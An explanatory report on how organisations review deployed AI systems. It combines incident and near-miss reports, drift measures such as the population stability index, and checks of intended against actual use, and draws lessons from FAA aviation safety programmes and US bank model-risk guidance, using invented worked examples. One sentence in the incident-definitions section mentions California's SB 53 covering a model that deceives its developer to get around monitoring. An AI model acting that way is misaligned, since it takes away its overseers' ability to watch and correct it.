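# Organisational reviews of deployed AI that combine incidents, near misses, performance drift and actual use

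## What the reviews combine and how one works

Hospitals, banks and government offices use AI systems to score, sort, recommend and write, and the people responsible for these systems need to know whether they still work. Testing before release gives only part of the answer, because developers test under controlled conditions on data they chose beforehand. The system's actual patients or customers may differ from that data from the start or become different over time. Some organisations therefore have a review routine, a recurring meeting or procedure with fixed inputs, named owners and the authority to change, restrict or stop an AI system.

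The most complete of these routines combine reports of events that caused harm or nearly did, measurements of the system's performance over time, and a comparison of what the organisation approved the system to do with what people actually do with it. Different teams tend to hold different parts of this evidence. A patient-safety office may have the reports and a data team the measurements, while no particular person or team knows how staff use the tool when they are busy. The evidence is often split between companies too, because the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) each have information the other lacks.

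### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, often because someone caught the error. For example, a scoring tool might rank a very sick patient last, but a nurse notices and moves the patient up the queue.

These are working definitions, and other sources define the terms differently. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too. They use "hazard" for a flaw in the system rather than an event, and the flaw becomes dangerous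 when the system meets a situation that exposes it.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same disagreement across databases and statutes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged "near harm" as well as harm. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no harm follows, as long as the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Wei and Heim saw no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues a year later shows little sign of one.

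An organisation can manage this by picking one definition and keeping to it, but the choice matters. If a review covers only actual harm, staff have no cases to discuss until someone has been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their systems for detecting trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They do not settle whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a model makes the same mistake on every patient of a certain type, the answer could change the monthly count from one to several dozen, so comparing months requires a fixed counting rule.

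Evidence about near misses has to come from an organisation's own staff and users, because public databases cannot supply it. The OECD monitor, for example, finds its cases in news coverage. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep around ten as incidents or hazards. When a nurse quietly corrects a bad score, the news does not report it.

### Drift, and the use people make of a system

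Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed system does its task. Input drift is a change in the cases or data the system receives. Either can happen without the other. A hospital may start to see older patients whom the model handles just as well as the rest. Or the mix of patients may stay the same while a new treatment changes which of them get worse, so the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

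*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a governance procedure for small medical-AI firms, makes finer distinctions between kinds of drift and pairs each with statistical tests. "Data drift" means input drift. "Concept drift" is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer, which the paper proposes tracking by plotting accuracy over time on control charts. "Calibration drift" occurs when a model still ranks patients in the right order but its percentages have become too high or too low, and "bias drift" occurs when a model that once treated groups fairly stops doing so.

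To measure performance drift directly, an organisation needs ground truth, the correct answer against which it judges an output. Ground truth often arrives late and sometimes never arrives. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next twelve months, so it expects five to default. The lender has to wait twelve months to compare that prediction with the actual number of defaults, which bankers call outcomes analysis. In the meantime, it can at least check whether its current customers resemble those whose records it used to build the model.

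The usual tool for that check is the population stability index. The analyst divides some attribute, such as age or income, into bins, then takes the share of people in each bin when the model was new (the expected share) and the share now (the actual share):

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

A bin adds nothing to the index if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A rise in one bin therefore cannot cancel a fall in another. The logarithm also gives great weight to growth in groups that used to be rare. A bin that grows from 1% to 8% of the population adds about 0.146 to the index, while one that grows from 50% to 57% adds about 0.009.

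By convention, analysts read a value below 0.1 as little shift, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate shift, and above 0.25 as a significant shift that calls for action. Organisations use these cut-offs as trigger thresholds, values fixed in advance that oblige them to investigate or act. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people apply the cut-offs without considering how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Minitab's documentation for its statistics software, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, already treats 0.2 as severe.

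Du Pisanie and colleagues agree that the rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but the obvious replacement, a significance test, can flag differences too small to matter because samples in banking are so large. They add that, whatever the threshold, the index cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how the bank measures them. For example, a scorecard might treat more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's file for marketing purposes, everyone has one more enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The index also doesn't measure how a shift affects the accuracy of the predictions, so a high value is only a reason to investigate.

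Intended use is the task, population, users and conditions for which an organisation approved a system. Reviewers compare this with actual use, which covers the people and cases staff apply the system to and what they do with its output. The decision outcome is what someone decided with the output and what then happened. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. These records can expose problems that accuracy figures would not show. For example, a model becomes more dangerous if staff begin to treat "low priority" as "safe to send home", even if its accuracy has not changed. Override rates are hard to interpret alone. A high rate may mean that the tool is poor or that staff are sceptical of it, and a rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its output. A reviewer has to examine some individual cases to find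 out which.

### One review cycle

**Collect.** Before the meeting, the review's owner gathers the new reports, the latest figures on performance and inputs, and any records of actual use. It helps to take reports from several groups. In a longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already filed.

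Organisations that monitor AI automatically still need people to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But people report less when they expect a penalty. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability, and observe that systems that serve both aims are rare in practice because each aim calls for a different design. A review that is also used to discipline staff will probably receive too few reports of near misses.

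A report is also of little use to investigators without the model version, the inputs and outputs, and any recent changes to settings or safeguards. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has separate fields for the system's intended use and actual use. It also lets the reporter mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown, so someone can file a report on the day of the event without overstating what they know.

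**Triage.** Someone then removes false alarms and duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. Too little filtering leaves reviewers with more reports than they can handle, and too much discards the unfamiliar case that mattered most. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that any rule for suppressing alerts be open to audit and never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly.

**Interpret together.** The people who understand the data and the people who understand the work now look at all of the evidence in one sitting. Nemteanu and colleagues consider automatic alerts insufficient and want data scientists, clinicians and ethics specialists to interpret the signals jointly. They have not yet piloted their proposed procedure, so it shows what informed designers think is necessary but not how much joint interpretation helps.

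For a serious single event, the group can attempt a causal analysis. One method is the fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could have produced it. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The framework sorts causes into properties of the system (such as its training data), features of the context (such as the tools it could access) and errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). Across many events, the group looks for contributing factors that recur. This requires consistent categories, and taxonomies differ on whether to classify an event by its cause or by the harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues consider this less of a problem than the conflict over definitions, because one database can carry several taxonomies at once.

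The group decides whether to leave the system alone, watch it more closely, retrain or recalibrate it, change the workflow around it, narrow or widen the approved use, or switch it off. Someone at the meeting needs the authority to order the chosen action, because otherwise the group can only give advice.

The review assigns **corrective actions**, which are changes the organisation makes because of a review finding. Each has an owner, a deadline and a later check that it worked. A resolution to "remind staff" is not a corrective action if it has no named owner or deadline.

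**At a later meeting, the group checks whether the change worked** by comparing the same measures before and after it. A closed ticket proves only that somebody did the work. The group also revisits the thresholds at this meeting. Sidhu and colleagues propose recalibrating them on a regular schedule, for example monthly or quarterly, and after every major change to the system. They also want a log of each recalibration, which is useful because raising a threshold reduces the number of alerts whether or not anything has improved.

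### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to score arriving patients and flag those who may have a dangerous condition. The hospital approved the model for adults. It scores 10,000 patients a month, of whom 2%, or 200, have the condition. At first, children make up 1% of the patients scored, and nobody worries about this small amount of unapproved use. Their share then rises to 8%. The condition is equally common in adults and children, but the model detects 80% of the cases in adults and 50% of those in children.

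| In one month | Adults | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scored, before the rise | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Patients scored, after the rise | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Cases, after the rise | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Cases detected (rounded) | 147 | 8 | 155 |
| Cases missed (rounded) | 37 | 8 | 45 |

The data team computes the stability index with two bins, adults and children. The children's bin contributes (0.08 − 0.01) × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.01), about 0.146. The adults' bin contributes (0.92 − 0.99) × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.99), about 0.005. The total is about 0.15, which is conventionally considered a moderate shift and is well below the 0.25 threshold for action. The index is this high only because the bins happen to separate children from adults. If the team had split patients at age 40 instead, with 40% of them under 40 at the outset and the adult age mix unchanged, the same influx of children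 would have produced an index of about 0.007, too low to prompt a closer look.

The overall detection rate has fallen only slightly, from 79.7% (0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 50%) to 77.6% (0.92 × 80% + 0.08 × 50%). With 200 cases a month, the standard error of the rate (the typical size of its random variation) is about 2.8 percentage points, so a drop of 2.1 points looks like ordinary monthly variation. The hospital would have to pool about eight months of cases before a drop of that size equalled two standard errors. This assumes that the hospital eventually learns about every case the model missed, which is optimistic.

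Meanwhile, staff file four near-miss reports, three of them about children. Four reports are too few to establish a rate. Staff may also be quicker to report a mistake about a child, which would produce the same pattern without any fault in the model.

A team that received only the moderate index, the dip within the noise or the handful of anecdotes could reasonably file it. In the meeting, someone compares all three with the hospital's approval, which covers only adults. The shift in inputs amounts to 800 patients a month for whom the hospital never approved the model, and the reports concern the same group. The data team therefore computes the detection rate for children separately and finds that the model detected 8 of 16 cases. A model that truly detected 80% of cases would do that badly on 16 patients less than one time in a hundred. The model is missing about 8 children a month, about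 5 more than the 3 or so it would miss at the adult detection rate.

Any data team that breaks down its results by enough attributes will find some group with an alarming figure by chance, so the example could make the method look better than it is. This risk is the main argument for including the intended use in the review. In the example, the approval document specified age before anyone had seen the results, so the team did not pick the age comparison from many it had tried.

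The hospital could have enforced the age limit without a meeting, through a software rule that blocks scores for anyone under 18, and it should install that rule. But many conditions of use do not correspond to a field in a database. If the hospital had approved the score as a second opinion, to be read after the nurse's own assessment, it would have been hard to check with software whether nurses still worked in that order.

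The review group might now decide that the hospital should immediately stop scoring children and send them to a nurse for assessment, with the head of the emergency department responsible for making the change within a week. Someone should also trace the missed children, since the three near-miss reports account for at most three of the eight, and the others may have come to harm that no one has connected with the model. At its next meeting, the group would check that the model no longer scores children and that they are not waiting longer than before. If the hospital wants a model that covers children, it can test one on children before widening the approval.

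### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, is about how far real organisations have settled these matters. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) first drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, with some help from language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside specialists (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). These add up to 216, although the document elsewhere refers to more than 250 participants. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks into themes, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

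NIST staff worked from notes rather than recordings, and they invited people to the smaller workshops for their expertise. The result is good evidence of what worries people who think about monitoring, but it cannot show how many organisations do any monitoring or how well they do it. It focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service and its infrastructure remain reliable. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and internal rules, and the last category covers large-scale impacts on society. Performance drift belongs under functionality,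 and much of what a reviewer would want to know about actual use belongs under human factors. Incident monitoring has no category of its own because Rao and colleagues regard it as a method that applies to all six. An organisation that gave each category to a separate team would therefore split up the evidence that a combined review needs to bring together.

As in the triage example, attendees said they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deviation, had trouble detecting drift, and rarely had good ground truth. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that research has neglected the subject.

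Attendees asked whether the developer, the deployer or an outside evaluator should do the monitoring, and who has to put things right after an incident. One of them asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The document records no settled answers to these questions. Attendees also asked which measures from pre-release testing still work after release, and how to divide the work between automated checks and human judgement.

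They also asked how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to events. There is probably no single right interval, because it depends on how fast informative cases accumulate. In the invented hospital, a weekly review would have covered about four sick children, too few to tell a bad model from chance variation. A yearly review would have covered enough, but by then the model would have missed nearly a hundred sick children.

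## How airlines read crew reports alongside flight data

Airlines had to decide who acts on safety findings, and how often to look for them, long before these questions arose for AI. In the United States, they can run two voluntary programmes with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the airline analyses data that its aircraft record on ordinary flights. Together, the programmes are an established example of the near-miss learning that several authors now want AI deployers to adopt.

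### From a report to a corrective action

According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the FAA first issued guidance on the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in January 1997, and the programme was still a test for pilots at a single airline when Sandia Laboratories studied it for a report published in May 2000. Mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers can now also take part. The current guidance is the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). To start an ASAP, an airline signs a memorandum with the FAA and, where there is one, the employees' union. Any party can withdraw at any time.

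Suppose a pilot lands after approaching the runway too fast and files a report. The programme's manager logs it and sends it to the event review committee before the next meeting. The committee has a management representative, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. They decide whether to accept the report, interview people if necessary, and agree on corrective action.

The committee works by consensus, which the FAA defines as a solution every member can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. Members need the freedom to decide on the spot, and the FAA warns that a programme will ultimately fail if their superiors overrule them. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation or about someone's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

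Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who filed it, provided they complete any corrective action, such as retraining. The airline cannot use the report to start disciplinary proceedings either, although it can still discipline someone based on what it learns independently.

The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule to deal with an emergency. It also excludes events outside the person's job, and reports that appear to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification, which the FAA can use in full as evidence. For other excluded reports, the FAA receives only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to investigate for itself. Sorting reports on arrival lets ASAP serve both learning and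 accountability, a combination that Wei and Heim consider rare, but it also means employees have to trust the committee.

The committee has more power over pilots than over the airline's procedures. It can make retraining a condition of a pilot's protection, but if the airline's procedures are at fault, it can only send a recommendation to the head of the department. The airline may adopt, modify or decline the recommendation, and the programme's manager records the reason for any refusal. Once a year the committee reviews its database to see whether past corrective actions reduced repeat events, and whether later changes to manuals, checklists or training have undone those actions.

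### Measurements from ordinary flights

FOQA uses data from aircraft sensors, so it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The sensors measure speed, altitude, flap position, engine power and much else, usually once a second, and a recorder stores the readings. When the FAA published *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* in 2004, some recorders could already store more than 2,000 kinds of reading. At that time, airline staff retrieved the data every 3 to 20 days or the aircraft transmitted it wirelessly, and software on the ground scanned it.

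The software looks for exceedances, which are readings beyond a limit the airline has set. An airline might count every flight in which the aircraft banks more than 45 degrees and consider contacting the crew if the angle reaches 60. The airline bases its limits on regulations, the aircraft's certified limits and its own procedures, so checking for exceedances compares how the crew flew with the approved way of flying.

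Analysts also study flights that stay within the limits. They can plot the highest speed on final approach for every flight, establish a baseline and watch whether the whole distribution shifts. If typical speeds rise gradually, the airline can notice before many flights exceed the limit.

Some exceedances are false alarms, such as those produced by a faulty sensor or by a pilot who correctly switches to a parallel runway and appears to have strayed off course. Analysts remove these before a monitoring team of airline and pilot representatives reviews the trends. The FAA recommends meetings every 30 days, where the airline's departments also hear how earlier corrective actions are working.

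Flight data normally carries no names. A "gatekeeper", usually a pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can identify a crew for a limited time and ask what happened. In the FAA's model plan, analysts have seven business days to check the data before the link to the crew is permanently removed. A Department of Transportation rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA can withdraw its approval, and the protection with it, if an airline fails to act on an adverse trend. In its 2026 filing *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, the FAA counted 57 operators with programmes and four awaiting approval.

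### An unstable approach in both programmes

On a stable approach, the aircraft descends along the right path at the right speed, with its landing gear and flaps set in good time. The FAA's sample list of FOQA events has separate entries for approaching too fast, too slowly, too high or too low, and for reaching 500 feet above the runway without the gear and flaps in position.

In an invented example, an airline makes 400 landings a month at one airport. Crews normally set the flaps late on 8 of them, or 2%. The number then rises to 24, or 6%. Analysts find the increase in every aircraft type but only at this airport, which makes a mechanical fault unlikely. The crews might be facing stronger tailwinds or a new arrival route, or they might have become careless.

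Three crews file ASAP reports explaining that air traffic controllers have started asking them to keep their speed up until they are close to the runway, which leaves too little time to slow down and extend the flaps. The airline can now take the matter up with the controllers and tell crews to refuse the request when they need to. It can then watch whether the figure falls back towards 2%, as long as the definition of "late" stays the same. Without the reports, the airline might have retrained pilots who already knew what to do. It also needed the flight data to tell whether the three reports reflected a pattern.

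The Flight Safety Foundation described results from flight-data monitoring (FOQA) for corporate operators, which fly business aircraft. In 2011 the most frequent event was an automatic warning that the aircraft was below its proper descent path, which occurred at nearly double the rate of the next event. Most of these aircraft had "ducked under" the path just before the runway. On average they crossed the runway threshold at 36.1 feet instead of the target 50. These measurements show where the problem occurred but not why the pilots flew low. They may have wanted to touch down early on short runways, for example, and a crew report or a call from the gatekeeper could establish the reason.

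Because the crew's identity is removed so quickly, analysts will often have to match reports and flight data by airport, aircraft type and month rather than by individual flight. They can also do this nationally. The Flight Safety Foundation described an FAA system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, in which analysts search anonymised flight data and written reports together. The FAA says the operators that contribute safety data to the system account for 99% of operations in US airspace.

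### Near misses as evidence about accidents

The FAA bases both programmes on the idea that minor events share causes with accidents, so an airline can remove those causes before anyone is hurt. This is plausible for the late flaps, because a crew that is still too fast at 500 feet is more likely to run off the end of the runway. But the idea is an assumption in the FAA's guidance, not a finding, and it will hold better for some accidents than for others. An accident that needs a rare combination of failures may have few recognisable near misses before it.

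A stronger claim is that accidents and near misses occur in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, argued in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion. Critics object that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Even if every accident begins as a near miss, the ratio need not be constant:

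Expected accidents = sum over all types of near miss of (number of events × chance that such an event becomes an accident)

Suppose an airline has 1,000 unstable approaches a year. In 900 of them, the aircraft is slightly fast over a long, dry runway, and the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million per approach. The other 100 are on short, wet runways, where the chance is 1 in 100,000. Eliminating the first group would cut unstable approaches by 90% but expected accidents by only about 8%. A review therefore has to consider how dangerous each type of event is, as well as how often it happens.

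Report counts have another difficulty, because people have to notice an event and then decide to report it:

Reports = events × share noticed × share of those reported

If crews notice half of 100 events and report a fifth of what they notice, the airline receives 10 reports. It would receive 20 if the number of events doubled, which would be bad news, or if crews became twice as willing to report, which would be good. Flight data from FOQA can often distinguish the two, because the recorder captures events whether or not anyone reports them. If reports double while exceedances stay level, crews are probably reporting a larger share of what they notice. This works only for events that sensors can detect, and a misheard instruction or a tired crew may leave no exceedance.

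### Evidence that the programmes work

According to the FAA, airlines with long experience of flight-data programmes, including British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines, agreed that the insights had prevented serious incidents and accidents. This is the airlines' own account of programmes they chose to run. The FAA also concedes that putting a monetary value on accidents that never happened is "almost impossible".

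Accidents are too rare for an airline to judge a safety programme simply by comparing accident counts. An imaginary airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per 5 million flights can expect one accident in ten years. If a programme halved the risk, the chance of a decade without an accident would rise from about 37% to 61%, so an accident-free decade would be weak evidence that the programme worked.

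Researchers can measure exceedances instead. In one fleet of Learjet 60 business jets, monthly exceedance rates from July 2006 to November 2010 fell during the programme, and analysts using a time-series analysis attributed significant reductions to quarterly feedback reports for pilots. This evidence is more informative than testimony because the analysts could relate changes in the rate to the feedback. But it comes from one fleet, and fewer exceedances need not mean proportionately fewer accidents.

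The Flight Safety Foundation's figures for corporate operators are less encouraging. Unstable approaches showed no discernible trend for five years, then fell in 2011 to their lowest rate since 2006. A single year's fall could be chance. Nobody can credit a long-term fall in accidents across the industry to these programmes alone, because airlines also changed their training, procedures and cockpit warning systems over the same decades, and those that volunteered for FOQA may have been more careful to begin with.

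### What AI deployers could copy

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want organisations that use AI to make near misses easy to report, protect staff who raise concerns, and follow a set routine for turning reports into new tests, interface changes and guidance. They draw on general research about safety in complex organisations. Their paper is a perspective piece and includes no trial of these measures.

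An opinion article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, draws on workplace safety to make a similar case. It describes an extradition case in which the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited two legal authorities that did not exist. Generative AI may have invented them. They passed from one document to another before someone identified them ahead of the main hearing, and they did not affect the outcome. The service checked 78 other cases by the same lawyer and shared the lesson internally. The article argues that such a review should also examine whether other staff could still make the same mistake with the same workflow. ASAP's committees have a comparable choice between retraining a pilot and recommending a new procedure.

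ASAP's protection would be hard to reproduce. The FAA can promise not to act against a pilot because it is the body that would take that action. A hospital or a council can promise not to discipline its own staff, but it usually cannot promise that a regulator won't act against them.

AI errors can also be harder to notice than flying errors. A crew will often know that an approach went badly, and the flight recorder captures it even if they don't. Anyone who looks up an invented legal case will find that it does not exist, but several readers could miss a slightly wrong summary of a real case. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential AI failures are plausible errors like this. An organisation that relied on staff reports would probably miss them and hear mainly about the absurd errors.

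Deployers that want a counterpart to the flight recorder have to keep the AI's original output as well as the finished work. The article on Apolitical gives the example of Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Police forces can set it to keep the first draft so that they can compare it with the report the officer submitted. Without the first draft, reviewers can't tell from the final report which errors the officer corrected.

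Even a complete log would have no equivalent of the limits FOQA uses to flag events. Software can detect a 60-degree bank from the reading alone, but a false sentence in a log may look like a true one, so someone has to check a sample of outputs against the facts. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose planting known errors in realistic work to see how many of them people catch. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted errors and found 12 real ones over the same period, the total number of real errors would be around 40. That estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the missed errors look like.

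## How banks check model predictions against results

Checking a bank's predictions about whether borrowers will repay is easier than searching a log for false sentences, because the bank eventually sees who repaid and can compare that with what it predicted. US supervisors have advised banks on such checks for decades. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

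In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out a fuller approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. Another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, SR 26-2.

### Purpose, validation and challenge

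In the 2011 guidance, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on wrong or misused outputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that even a sound model is risky if a bank applies it outside the setting its developers intended. A bank may do this deliberately when it launches a new product, or without noticing when its customers' behaviour changes.

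Developers begin by stating the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that a private buyer will default on a car loan within twelve months. This statement determines which past loans they should learn from and what counts as a correct prediction. Reviewers can later use it to identify uses outside that purpose, such as assessing a loan to a business.

The bank records each model's purpose in its model inventory, a central list. Under the 2011 guidance, an entry should also list the products the model is for, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks. A reviewer can then compare intended use with actual use by reading one entry, if it is up to date.

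Validation means checking that a model performs as the bank expects, and the guidance divides it into three parts. One part, **conceptual soundness**, concerns the model's design. For the car-loan model, validators would ask whether the assumptions make sense, whether the past loans resemble the bank's current ones, and how much a small change in an input such as income changes the predictions.

**Ongoing monitoring** begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data still arrives correctly and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the predictions with those of another model and look for changes in products, customers or markets that make the model less suitable.

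**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's predictions with what happened. The bank sets an acceptable range in advance and must adjust or rebuild the model if results consistently fall outside it.

Monitoring also covers overrides, where staff go against the model's recommendation. A high override rate has several possible explanations, so the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to track how the overridden cases turned out. Suppose a model rejects 200 applicants, predicting that 10% of them would default, and loan officers lend to them anyway. The bank should expect 20 defaults. If only 8 occur, the officers probably had useful information that the model lacks, and the developers should find out what it is. Overrides in the other direction are less informative, because when an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

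Someone also has to be willing and able to tell managers that a profitable model is wrong. The guidance calls this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. They need the right incentives, technical competence and enough influence. A validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on lending volume, and a junior analyst has too little influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

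The people who use a model can also criticise it, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Loan officers who earn commission will probably complain sooner about a model that refuses good applicants than about one that accepts bad ones.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, although the review could simply confirm earlier work. Risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and to report problems along with a plan for corrective action. If developers adjusted a model, the bank was to compare both versions' predictions with actual results. A new version that did no better than the old one probably needed more work before replacing it.

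The same principles applied to models from outside providers. The bank remained responsible for using its own results to validate its use of the model, even if the provider kept the code secret.

### A back-test of 5,000 loans

Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. The period must be as long as the forecast, which is twelve months for the car-loan model.

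In this invented example, the bank uses its car-loan model on 5,000 loans and predicts a 2% chance of default for each. It therefore expects 100 defaults, but 130 occur. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) is:

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9 defaults

The result is about 3 standard deviations above the forecast, which is too far to attribute to chance. The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the model to predict the observed rate of 2.6%.

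The developers built the model for private car buyers, but a validator checks the loans against the model's statement of purpose and finds that 600 of them went to small businesses buying vans.

| | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Standard deviations above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 4,400 | 88 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Van loans | 600 | 12 | 30 | 5.2 |
| All loans | 5,000 | 100 | 130 | 3.0 |

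Van loans make up 12% of the total but account for 18 of the 30 extra defaults. Defaults on car loans were somewhat above the forecast, but the difference could easily be chance. The main fault therefore lies in how the bank used the model.

If the bank recalibrated the whole model to 2.6%, it would predict about 114 defaults on the car loans, where 100 occurred, and about 16 on the van loans, where 30 occurred. The bank would then overcharge or turn away some reliable car buyers and still underestimate the risk on van loans by nearly half.

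A better corrective action would be to stop using the model for vans immediately, have an underwriter assess van-loan applications, and name someone to develop and test a separate model. The bank should also find out who extended the model to vans and why the inventory didn't reflect it. It can leave the car-loan predictions alone for now. If the figures were the same in each of the next two years, the combined result would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the forecast, and it would then be reasonable to recalibrate the model for cars.

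The calculation has a weakness, because borrowers do not default independently. They share an economy, and a rise in unemployment affects many of them at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, n the number of loans and p the default rate, the standard deviation becomes:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If defaults on any two loans have a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of defaults among all 5,000 loans rises from 9.9 to about 24. The 30 extra defaults are then about 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast, so an unlucky year could explain them.

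The comparison between cars and vans is more reliable, because both groups went through the same year. The van loans defaulted at 5.0% and the car loans at about 2.3%, a gap of nearly 4 standard errors. Small businesses may still suffer more than private buyers in a bad year, but the bank could not have known this because it had never tested the model on small businesses.

Banks have a similar problem when they forecast trading losses. Value-at-risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Three losses above that level would be unremarkable if they were spread over the year, but three in one week would suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted banks to check whether these losses cluster, as well as count them.

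The loan bank also had to wait a year to compare the model's predictions with results. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures for models with long forecasts. Tracking missed payments in the first three months might have revealed the problem with the van loans much sooner. The population stability index might have shown the change in borrowers even earlier, but not its effect on defaults.

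### What changed in April 2026

The agencies kept effective challenge, the statement of purpose and the three parts of validation. They now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

They also replaced the annual review with a schedule that depends on the model. A central consideration is materiality, which combines the model's exposure (how much the bank's business depends on its output) with its purpose (for example, whether the bank needs it to meet a regulatory requirement). More material models warrant closer oversight. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming important.

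The OCC had already moved in this direction for community banks, which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets. In October 2025, it promised not to give these banks negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly they validated their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

Under the new guidance, non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism of a bank of any size. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. If a bank never compared its predictions with actual defaults, an examiner could no longer object just because the guidance recommends it. The examiner would have to show that the omission had led to something unsafe or unlawful. SR 11-7 had no equivalent statement about non-compliance, according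 to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the consultancy Management Solutions.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their general risk management. The guidance still covers machine-learning credit scores that are neither generative nor agentic.

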